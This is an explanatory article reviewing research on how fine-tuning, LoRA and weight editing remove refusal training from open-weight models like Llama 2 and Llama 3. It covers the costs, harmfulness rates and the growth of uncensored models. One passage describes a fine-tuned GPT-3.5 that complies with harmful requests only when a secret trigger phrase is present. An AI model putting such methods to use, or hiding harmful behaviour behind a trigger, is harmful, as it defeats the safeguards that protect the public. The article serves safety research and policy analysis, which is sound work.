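# How fine-tuning removes refusals of criminal requests from open-weight language models

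## How models are trained to refuse, and why further training can undo it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, malware, violence and other crimes. This training changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Experiments in October 2023 confirmed that this makes refusals easy to remove.

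A closed model runs only on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for download. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, whereas a published model can run on any sufficiently powerful computer and nobody can recall it.

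### From text prediction to a chat assistant

Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, is a convenient example because Meta described its training at length. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Pre-training the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, took about 1.7 million graphics-processor hours, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023).

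Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has learned much of what its training data contained, including the unpleasant parts. Meta chose not to remove toxic material from the data because it reasoned that a model that had seen such text would be better at tasks like detecting hate speech. A classifier rated about 0.2 percent of the documents as probably toxic.

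Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. It is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. Annotators wrote prompts together with good answers, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 of them, having found that quality mattered more than quantity. After that came reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Its basic training loss was

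−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred, y₂ the one they rejected, r the score that the reward model gives, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Meta collected more than 1.4 million such comparisons, covering helpfulness and safety, and trained the chat model towards answers that scored highly.

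### Meta's safety training

Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's safety training had three steps and used much the same methods as the rest of its fine-tuning, but with different data.

Meta first trained the model on demonstrations. Annotators wrote prompts likely to draw a bad answer, for instance about theft, terrorism or human trafficking, and then wrote the safe answer the model should give instead. After only a few thousand demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and Meta moved on to reinforcement learning.

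In this second step, annotators again wrote hostile prompts, but now they chose the safest of several answers from the model. Meta used their choices to train a reward model for safety, separate from the one for helpfulness because the two aims can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them. Touvron and colleagues show the effect of this training with a request for a scam email. An early version of the model wrote the email, and the final version declined and explained why.

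The third step was safety context distillation. A model answers more carefully when a line before the prompt tells it to be safe and responsible, so Meta generated answers with such a line and then trained the model to give the same answers without it. Using this method on every prompt made some answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

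Alongside these steps, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke the model into unsafe answers, and Meta used their findings in further training. On the 7-billion-weight version, successful provocations fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. In a final test with roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters found violations about as often as, or less often than, in ChatGPT and several open-weight competitors. On a separate test, fine-tuning cut the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion version from 24.6 percent to 0.01 percent.

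This was a serious effort by the standards of 2023, and the results were good. Touvron and colleagues suggested that the chat models might be a suitable substitute for closed ones, and wrote that Meta had tried to "diminish any capabilities" the models might have offered for misuse such as cybercrime. They also warned that the content standards behind the ratings probably favoured Meta's own models. The ratings cover only the weights as Meta released them, not the modified versions that downloaders can make.

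### Refusals inside the model and filters around it

A developer can place safeguards inside the model, such as the refusals that safety training produces, or around it. Safeguards around the model include filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. The developer can also monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Developers increasingly combine these measures so that one catches what another misses, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

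Publishing the weights separates the model's refusals from the other safeguards. A filter is separate software, so whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too. Meta offered sample code for checking Llama 2's inputs and outputs but could not make anyone use it. Llama 2's licence and acceptable use policy prohibit unlawful uses but do not technically prevent them. Only the refusals are built into the downloaded model, because they are part of the weights.

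### One procedure, two directions

Fine-tuning on examples has a simple mathematical form. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, it looks for the change ΔΦ to the current weights Φ that does the following:

maximise Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; Φ + ΔΦ)

Here x is a prompt, y is its target answer, and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. P is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every target answer in the dataset. The procedure chooses the weight change that makes the target answers most probable.

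Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula whatever the target answers contain, so it adds refusals when those answers decline harmful requests and removes them when they comply. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, but it also makes some answers more probable and others less so, and later training can shift those probabilities back. Neither method has a separate safety component that a developer could turn on permanently.

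What might have protected large models is cost. Training all the weights of a model with tens of billions of them takes far more memory than running it. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, removed much of this obstacle with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which they designed for ordinary customisation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices, each of which turns an input x into an output h = Wx. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

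h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.2 percent as many. The method relies on the hypothesis that a low-rank product BA can express the change a model needs for a new task, and it often can. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file that stored the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can keep BA as a separate file or add it into W, after which the model runs as fast as before.

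### Why refusals come out so easily

Many people can alter a model because training is cheap. A small amount of training can undo months of work partly because safety training leaves the model's underlying knowledge intact. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as making a model less likely to show a harmful capability without removing the capability itself, which comes from pre-training. Someone removing refusals therefore doesn't need to teach the model anything about crime. On this account, Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to avoid certain topics but probably did much less to reduce what it could do.

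The two kinds of training also differ greatly in size. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons average about 800 tokens each, or roughly 1.1 billion tokens in total, against 2 trillion in pre-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that this kind of imbalance makes models "elastic", meaning that they readily return to their pre-training behaviour. In its main experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points of fine-tuning, then compared training an earlier copy to behave like a later one with training the later copy to behave like the earlier one. Training back towards the earlier copy gave the lower training loss in every model and dataset they tried. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same idea as each dataset pulling on the model in proportion to its size, so that the pre-training data far outweighs the alignment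 data. Elasticity is a metaphor, however, and does not explain what changes inside the model.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific explanation, which it calls shallow safety alignment. It compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Refusals also tend to start the same way. On a test set of 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. Such an opening can make even a model without safety training refuse. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording, when it was given the first words of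 a refusal, because a text that begins by declining usually goes on declining.

Safety training can look thorough even when it changes only how a model begins its answers. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the first probability and leaving the second unchanged. Qi and colleagues think that standard methods encourage this. Human annotators do not write answers that start to comply and then turn into refusals, and in reinforcement learning a model that already opens with a refusal seldom produces the harmful openings for which it could lose reward.

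Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why refusal training mainly affects the first tokens of a response. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the later tokens with some confidence. Training corrects a model in proportion to its errors, so most of the correction comes from the first tokens. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were closer to one half. Those are high for ordinary language but support only a weaker version of the result.

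Fine-tuning seems to remove refusals by acting on the same first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues found that these tokens received the largest corrections, and that six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. When they changed the procedure so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens could hardly change, the share after a full run was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under the ordinary procedure. This is good evidence that the opening words causally affect whether the model refuses. The modified procedure suits a company that fine-tunes closed models for its customers, because the company controls how the training is done, but a person with downloaded weights can use the ordinary procedure instead.

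The same researchers also trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. The model held up better against several kinds of attack, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, so shallowness cannot be the only weakness. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow and proposes a design that has the model assess a request before deciding how to answer.

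### Whether safety has a place inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model instead of in its output. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated that about 3 percent of the weights in Llama 2-Chat models mattered for safety without mattering much for general ability. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training changes the model along a few directions, and that this change acts mainly on unsafe requests. Both findings suggest that safety depends on a small part of the model, but locking that part may not protect refusals. When Wei and colleagues froze the critical weights, fine-tuning still removed refusals in all but the mildest cases, possibly by building new routes around those weights.

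Later work found refusal to be more varied than Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024, when they traced it to a single direction, roughly one pattern in the model's internal activity. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of such patterns with up to five dimensions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven sets of refusals and related responses, from crime to unanswerable questions, and found distinct directions that share a common core. Which direction was used mostly affected how the model refused, and much less whether it refused. The shared core still leaves refusal rather vulnerable to removal.

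In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no set of directions in the weights that affected only safety. The directions that made harmful training more effective did the same for training in mathematics, and filtering out the harmful part of an update reduced useful learning about as much as harmful learning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that the supposed safety regions shift with the dataset used to find them. If these results hold, a developer cannot protect refusals by shielding one part of the model from change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, even training on an unrelated task that at first avoids the directions important for safety will later start changing the weights along them.

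Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, offer what may be the best reconciliation so far. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until neither answered any harmful request in the test set, and then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then answered between 60 and 86 percent of the harmful requests. General ability also fell, though less sharply, in one case by 14 points on a standard knowledge test. Inside the model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the intact model into the altered one restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. On this view, the model still detects that a request is harmful, but fine-tuning breaks the late step that turns this into a refusal.

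The repair took correspondingly little data, as ten examples of safe answers brought harmful responses back to zero. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for much larger models or for those that went through full reinforcement learning. A developer can make such a repair only on copies it controls, and after publication most copies of an open-weight model belong to other people.

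## The experiments of October 2023

Meta recommended in its guide to Llama 2 that developers fine-tune the models for their particular products, and in August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Safety tests at the time mostly covered models as their developers had released them. In October 2023, three papers reported how refusals changed when users could fine-tune the models themselves.

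### Ten harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests still refuses them after a customer fine-tunes it. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers fine-tune by uploading data to OpenAI without seeing the weights, and the version of Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion weights, which the team could train directly.

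The researchers took 11 categories of prohibited use from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all. The categories include malware, fraud and violence, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so not every request concerns a crime. The researchers left out medical and legal advice and high-risk government decisions because the unmodified models mostly answered such requests, even though the policies prohibited them.

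GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, then scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. To check GPT-4's scoring, four of the researchers scored 400 answers under the same rules. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.54 on the exact scores and 0.79 on whether an answer was harmful, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 therefore applied the rules much as the researchers did, although people outside the team might have scored some answers differently.

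The table gives the harmfulness rates that Qi and colleagues measured before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
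| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The altered models complied with many kinds of test requests, none of which had appeared in the training data. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude in a policy brief on the same experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, that the training removed the guardrails without adding new behaviour. That is the most plausible reading, since ten examples cannot contain the knowledge needed to answer hundreds of requests in eleven areas.

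The GPT-3.5 model trained on 100 harmful examples also kept most of its general ability. Its score on a standard test of conversation fell from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10, and it improved on some legal tasks and got worse at others. Screening the training data was not enough to preserve refusals, because the researchers could also remove them with data that the available filters passed as harmless.

### Ordinary data and a partial remedy

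The lower half of the table covers customers who mean no harm. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used datasets of about 50,000 and 15,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers. Training on either one weakened refusals in both models. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, but a customer would have had little reason to look for it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes the original safeguards still work.

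Before training, the researchers removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a customer who had taken no precautions. This limits how far the results generalize, because training on the complete datasets might have removed fewer refusals.

In both models, malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where harmless data weakened refusals most. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these areas less well, or that the pre-training text may have contained more about them, but they did not test either idea. Their explanations for why harmless data weakens refusals at all are also tentative. Fine-tuning may undo part of the model's earlier training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for refusal.

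Mixing examples of refusals into the training data made the model less harmful, but in every case it remained less safe than before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples alone had a harmfulness rate of 91.8 percent. Adding 10 refusals lowered the rate to 72.1 percent, 50 to 26.4 percent, and 100 to 23.0 percent. With the Alpaca dataset, the rate fell from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent, and doubling the number of refusals from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

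Only a closed provider can enforce this remedy. OpenAI runs the training on its own machines, so it can add safe examples to every customer's data, even if the customer objects. A person who has downloaded Llama 2 runs the training alone and can leave them out. A closed provider can also test each fine-tuned model before deploying it. This would catch many accidents, but it is weaker against deliberate abuse. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 that had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent on the ordinary test and 63.3 percent when a secret phrase was added to the same requests.

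### The largest Llama on one graphics processor

Fine-tuning easily removed refusals from the smallest Llama 2 model, but larger models are more capable and more expensive to train. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) of Palisade Research tested whether fine-tuning would also work on the largest Llama 2 model, and how much it would cost. They used LoRA to keep the cost down. They altered the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each on a single graphics processor and for less than $200, including machine rental.

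Lermen and colleagues first used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions that other researchers had compiled earlier in 2023. The altered 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of them, whereas the original refused nearly all. But AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its instructions are variations on one question about bombs) and omits some of the gravest risks, such as biological weapons, so they wrote a second test, RefusalBench. It has 783 requests in seven categories: hate, harassment, illegal activity, homicide, misinformation, hacking and weapons. People wrote the first requests in each category, and GPT-4 produced about ten variations of each request.

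On RefusalBench, software counted 618 refusals from the original 70-billion-parameter model and 3 from the altered one. A person who read all 783 of the altered model's answers found 4 refusals. The refusal rate fell from 79 percent to about half a percent.

The 70-billion-parameter model kept its general ability after fine-tuning. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Differences this small mean little. Lermen and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Mixtral, an open-weight model from another developer, and both scores fell by less than 0.01.

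People can often get around refusals without fine-tuning by using jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply. A simple jailbreak cut the original Llama models' refusals on AdvBench to between 30 and 50 percent, and the altered models refused nothing with the same prompt. Lermen and colleagues also tried a few automatically generated jailbreaks, which often failed or confused the model. That trial was small and informal, but it suggests a practical advantage of fine-tuning, which changes the model once, whereas a jailbreak has to work each time someone uses it.

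### BadLlama and its human raters

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. The three people who wrote the LoRA paper also worked on *BadLlama*, and both projects used RefusalBench, so their results are not fully independent. Fully independent confirmation comes from Qi and colleagues and from another group, cited in *BadLlama*, that trained two Llama 2-Chat models on 100 harmful examples and got harmful answers to about 99 percent of 200 test questions.

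BadLlama, the altered model, refused 2.11 percent of the AdvBench instructions, compared with 99.03 percent for the original. When the researchers gave it up to three attempts, it refused none. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard tests of general ability.

In the more valuable part of the study, Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to read the answers to RefusalBench from BadLlama, the original model and an uncensored model that volunteers had already published. The contractors saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had written each one. They disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal in 3 percent of cases, which the researchers settled. By this count, BadLlama complied with about 99.5 percent of requests in most categories and about 90 percent of those for hate speech. Software that looks for stock phrases had therefore not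 exaggerated the loss of refusals by much, at least for this model.

### What the cost comparison measures

Gade and colleagues set the price of BadLlama against the price of the model they had altered. Meta reported 368,640 graphics-processor hours for pre-training the 13-billion version. At $1.50 an hour, this comes to

368,640 × $1.50 = $552,960

The fine-tuning that produced BadLlama cost less than $200 at the same rate, even though it trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) put the figure at about $160 in *unRLHF*, a blog post of 12 October. Pre-training the model therefore took more than 2,700 times as much computing as undoing its refusals. The gap is wider for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose 1.7 million hours of pre-training would have cost roughly $2.6 million and which Lermen and colleagues also altered for under $200.

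For $200, a person with the weights gets the use of a model that few people could afford to build. The larger figure covers pre-training but not the annotators, the testers or the safety training, so it does not measure what Meta spent on the refusals. The smaller figure leaves out the researchers' time, and the blog post describes a summer of work that included an earlier method, which gave erratic results. Someone repeating the experiment would need some skill as well as $200, although much less skill than it takes to build a model.

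It is also unclear how much protection the refusals gave in the first place. Meta had published the base versions of Llama 2 alongside the chat versions, which surprised Gade and colleagues. A base model has no safety training to remove, so anyone could have trained one into an assistant that had never learned to refuse. Gade and colleagues started from the chat model because a base model needs more training before it is useful. Removing Llama 2's refusals therefore mainly saved effort. It would matter more if a developer published only the safety-trained version.

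### Not refusing and being useful

A model that no longer refuses criminal requests may still be of little use to a criminal, because its answers may be wrong, vague, or about a slightly different question. The October papers addressed this problem to different degrees, which affects how much one can conclude from them.

The crudest measure is phrase matching, in which software searches each answer for expressions such as "I cannot" and counts a refusal if it finds one. Lermen and colleagues relied on it for most of their results, and all three papers used it for AdvBench. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, points out that this method measures the form of an answer and not its content. It can count a harmless answer as a successful attack and miss a harmful answer that opens with a warning.

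Qi and colleagues compared phrase matching with their GPT-4 judge and found that phrase matching erred in both directions. After GPT-3.5 was trained on Alpaca, 44.6 percent of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but only 31.8 percent received the worst score from the judge. In one case, a request for a forum post promising a betting system that always wins produced a post about responsible gambling. When GPT-3.5 was trained on ten harmful examples instead, the compliance rate was 77.0 percent by phrase matching and 88.8 percent by the judge, partly because some harmful answers included a remark that the act was illegal.

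Gade and colleagues assessed usefulness most directly. A model sometimes avoids a request by following a milder version of it, which they called a deflection, so they asked one person to rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). The original model's answers were completely unhelpful, and BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful. This is a large change, though much less impressive than a compliance rate of 99.5 percent. The ratings were also the impressions of a single person, who could tell whether an answer looked helpful but not whether it would have worked.

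Hardly anyone can judge that safely for criminal instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around the difficulty by making models refuse harmless questions, for instance in mathematics, and then checking whether the answers were right once they had bypassed the refusals. They defined the loss as

(original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

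and counted only the questions that the model answered. If a model solves 80 percent of the problems before and 20 percent after, for example, it has lost three quarters of its accuracy. Across eight methods, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent, and it was large for methods that substantially reworded the question. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports a similar pattern. It tried 37 jailbreaks on a model that had no refusals to begin with, and those that worked best on safety-trained models tended to make this model's answers worse.

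Both results mainly concern prompts, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model, even though it leaves the user's question unchanged. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tested this on six newer models with between 4 and 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning substantially reduced their refusals, but it also lowered their general performance by 13.4 percent on average. They invented facts more often, and the share of their conversation summaries that contained errors rose by 41 percentage points. Three of the six became slightly or considerably worse at helping with cyberattacks. Halloran concludes that a lower refusal rate is necessary for harmful capability but not sufficient.

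Much of the damage was to the models' ability to follow instructions, which neither MMLU nor HellaSwag measures. This helps explain how such losses are compatible with the steady MMLU scores of 2023. The training data may also have contributed, since nearly all of it was unrelated text. A second method in the same study, which edits the weights without any training, reduced performance by only 2.2 percent, so whether a model keeps almost all of its ability depends on how its refusals are removed.

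The October experiments showed that fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply and that the altered models then give answers that usually look helpful. None of the papers looked for offences committed with an altered model, or tested whether a person could do more harm with one than with a search engine, so the link to actual harm remained a matter of judgement. Qi and colleagues called their own assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and wrote that judging how realistic and how large the harm was would take experts in each field. Gade and colleagues expected deception, harassment and disinformation to be the most harmful uses of Llama 2 but wrote that nobody knew how serious they would be.

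### What the researchers withheld and recommended

All three teams held back material that would have made misuse easier. Lermen's and Gade's teams did not release their altered models, their training data or the details of their methods. Qi's team withheld its 330 requests and the models' unedited answers, some of which contained what looked like working links to malicious websites. OpenAI's checks on training data had not stopped the team's experiments, and the team told OpenAI about its results before publication.

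Both Llama papers concluded that developers should test what fine-tuning can do to a model before they decide whether to publish its weights. Gade and colleagues cited how cheaply refusals can be removed and the greater harm that future models could do. Lermen and colleagues added that publication is irreversible, but acknowledged that public weights have benefits, since other developers can build on models they could never afford to train and some safety research depends on access to the weights.

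Henderson and colleagues wanted providers to warn customers that refusals may not survive fine-tuning, companies to share the tools that would let customers restore them, and governments to protect researchers who test models responsibly. They also argued that a closed model which customers can fine-tune carries much the same risk as an open-weight one, so policy should not depend on which kind a model is. Their results supported this with respect to how easily refusals can be removed, since removing them from GPT-3.5 had cost 20 cents. The comparison is less convincing when it comes to fixing the problem later, because OpenAI could improve its checks, add safe examples to customers' data or close the service, while Meta could do none of this for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Henderson and colleagues accepted that closed models might prove easier to protect in future,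 with some loss of privacy for customers.

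## From experiments to ready-made uncensored models, 2023 to 2026

The researchers of October 2023 did not release their altered models, but hobbyists were already publishing their own. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests, usually to share it. A person who downloads one needs no training data or knowledge of fine-tuning. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 new models without effective safeguards appeared on the largest platform for sharing AI models in April 2023, and 872 in March 2025.

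### The makers and their reasons

Many early uncensored models came from a small change to ordinary instruction tuning. Their makers took a public dataset of instructions and answers, deleted the answers that refused or moralised, and trained a base model on the rest, so that it never learned to refuse.

Eric Hartford, who made some of the best-known uncensored models, explained why in May 2023. He argued that safety-trained models reflected one culture's values and refused legitimate requests, such as help with a novel whose characters do terrible things. He also thought that software on a person's own computer should do what that person wants, and that people who want to add their own safeguards should be able to start from a model without someone else's.

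The makers' descriptions suggest that they care most about fiction and adult content. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified, about 44 percent advertised uncensored answers in general, 30 percent adult role-play and 20 percent adult storytelling, with many models in more than one group. Another 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity and 390 medicine or anatomy. These subjects have many legitimate users. Security testers, for instance, break into systems with the owner's permission and need the same techniques as criminals, but a safety-trained model may refuse to help them because nothing in the request proves who is asking.

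Some makers of uncensored models are businesses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, describes a firm that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones.

These are reasonable grounds for wanting a model that refuses less. The argument from autonomy is strongest for what people do on their own computers, and weaker for publishing an altered model, since the publisher can't control who downloads it. Removing only the unwanted refusals is also hard, so a model altered for writing thrillers will probably help with fraud as well.

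### From $200 to a single command

In 2023, removing refusals from the largest Llama 2 model cost up to $200. In July 2024, Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* that the same change to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's next model, took 45 minutes on one graphics processor and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger version and one minute for the smaller.

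Most of the savings came from general progress in fine-tuning, such as storing the fixed weights in a quarter of the usual space and using the processor more efficiently. Developers had made these improvements for ordinary customers, but anything that makes fine-tuning cheaper also makes it cheaper to remove refusals.

Volkov tested the altered models on 510 harmful requests and found far fewer refusals, while their scores on exam-style questions hardly changed. He warned that his measure counted any attempt to answer, so a model could score well by writing gibberish. He had judged the quality of the answers only by eye. The price also does not account for the training data, which came from Palisade Research's earlier experiments, or the skill of the person doing the work.

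However, only one person needs that skill, because the result can be an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that others attach to their own copies of the model. According to Volkov, a good uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 appeared publicly 20 days after Meta released the model.

The maker of that version used a method hobbyists call abliteration instead of fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues had just traced refusal to a pattern in a model's internal activity, and hobbyists began editing weights to suppress that pattern. Abliteration needs no training, though at first it required some programming and an understanding of how the model works inside.

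In November 2025, a free program reduced the procedure to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. During those four and a half months, the number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

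The program probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, and the rest still came to about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89. Some of the rest may also have been made with the program, since 21 percent of all the originals came with no information about how they were made.

People who make uncensored models tend to start from whichever open-weight models are popular. Chinese models were the base for 1 percent of new uploads in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since then. A developer that stopped publishing weights would therefore remove only part of the supply.

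### Refusals in models people can download

Lin and colleagues, 10a Labs and Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) all surveyed the same hosting platform, but they searched it differently and counted different things.

| Survey | How it found uncensored models | Entries counted | Uncensored models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Links to other models and to training datasets | 11,598, up to July 2025 | 84 |
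| Sokhansanj | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608, up to September 2025 | 20 |
| 10a Labs | Keywords and known makers' accounts, then an AI classifier | 12,360, January 2024 to March 2026 | None |

These totals are not counts of distinct models. About three quarters of the entries in Lin and colleagues' survey are compressed versions of other models. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, and the rest of its total was blended models and datasets.

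The surveys also include models that nobody altered to remove refusals. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, so their download figures are a poor measure of demand for uncensored models. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which may have picked up some models that still refuse criminal requests.

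Uncensored models are easy to find but make up a small share of downloads. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of them in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model with its safety training intact. One user can also account for many downloads.

For the main test, Sokhansanj chose 20 altered models from the major families and compared them with five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. The September 2025 preprint had reported 74.1 and 18.8 percent, which the journal version replaced a month later. These rates apply only to the models tested, though they are sometimes cited together with the 8,608 entries.

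An AI judge classified the answers. Sokhansanj sorted 300 answers by hand and compared five judges' classifications with his own. The worst judge agreed with him on whether a model had complied 68.3 percent of the time, and the best, which he used, agreed 99.7 percent of the time. Some of the requests concern Chinese rules on political content and have little to do with crime. For harmful instructions, including help with fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

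Lin and colleagues tested their sample with 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models complied with 69.3 percent of the requests, compared with 23.1 percent for 22 models with safeguards. The researchers measured compliance by phrase matching, so these figures show only that a model did not refuse. However, an AI judge also rated the uncensored models' answers as more harmful, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 1.9. Uncensored models made by fine-tuning complied with 77.6 percent of requests, compared with 20.6 percent for the original models.

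The uncensored models complied with 89 percent of requests about malware and 79 percent of those about fraud or deception, but with only 40 percent of those for adult content. The loss of refusals was greater for these crimes than for adult content, even though the makers of many of these models advertise adult content.

The 2023 result therefore still holds for newer models, although ready-made uncensored models are less consistent than those in the experiments. Many people of differing skill made the ready-made models, using several methods. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test answered nearly every request, while others still refused many. Model size made no clear difference, but the test included only models that fit on powerful home computers, not the largest open-weight models.

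Newer safeguards have made little difference. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps.

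### Why copies outlast the original

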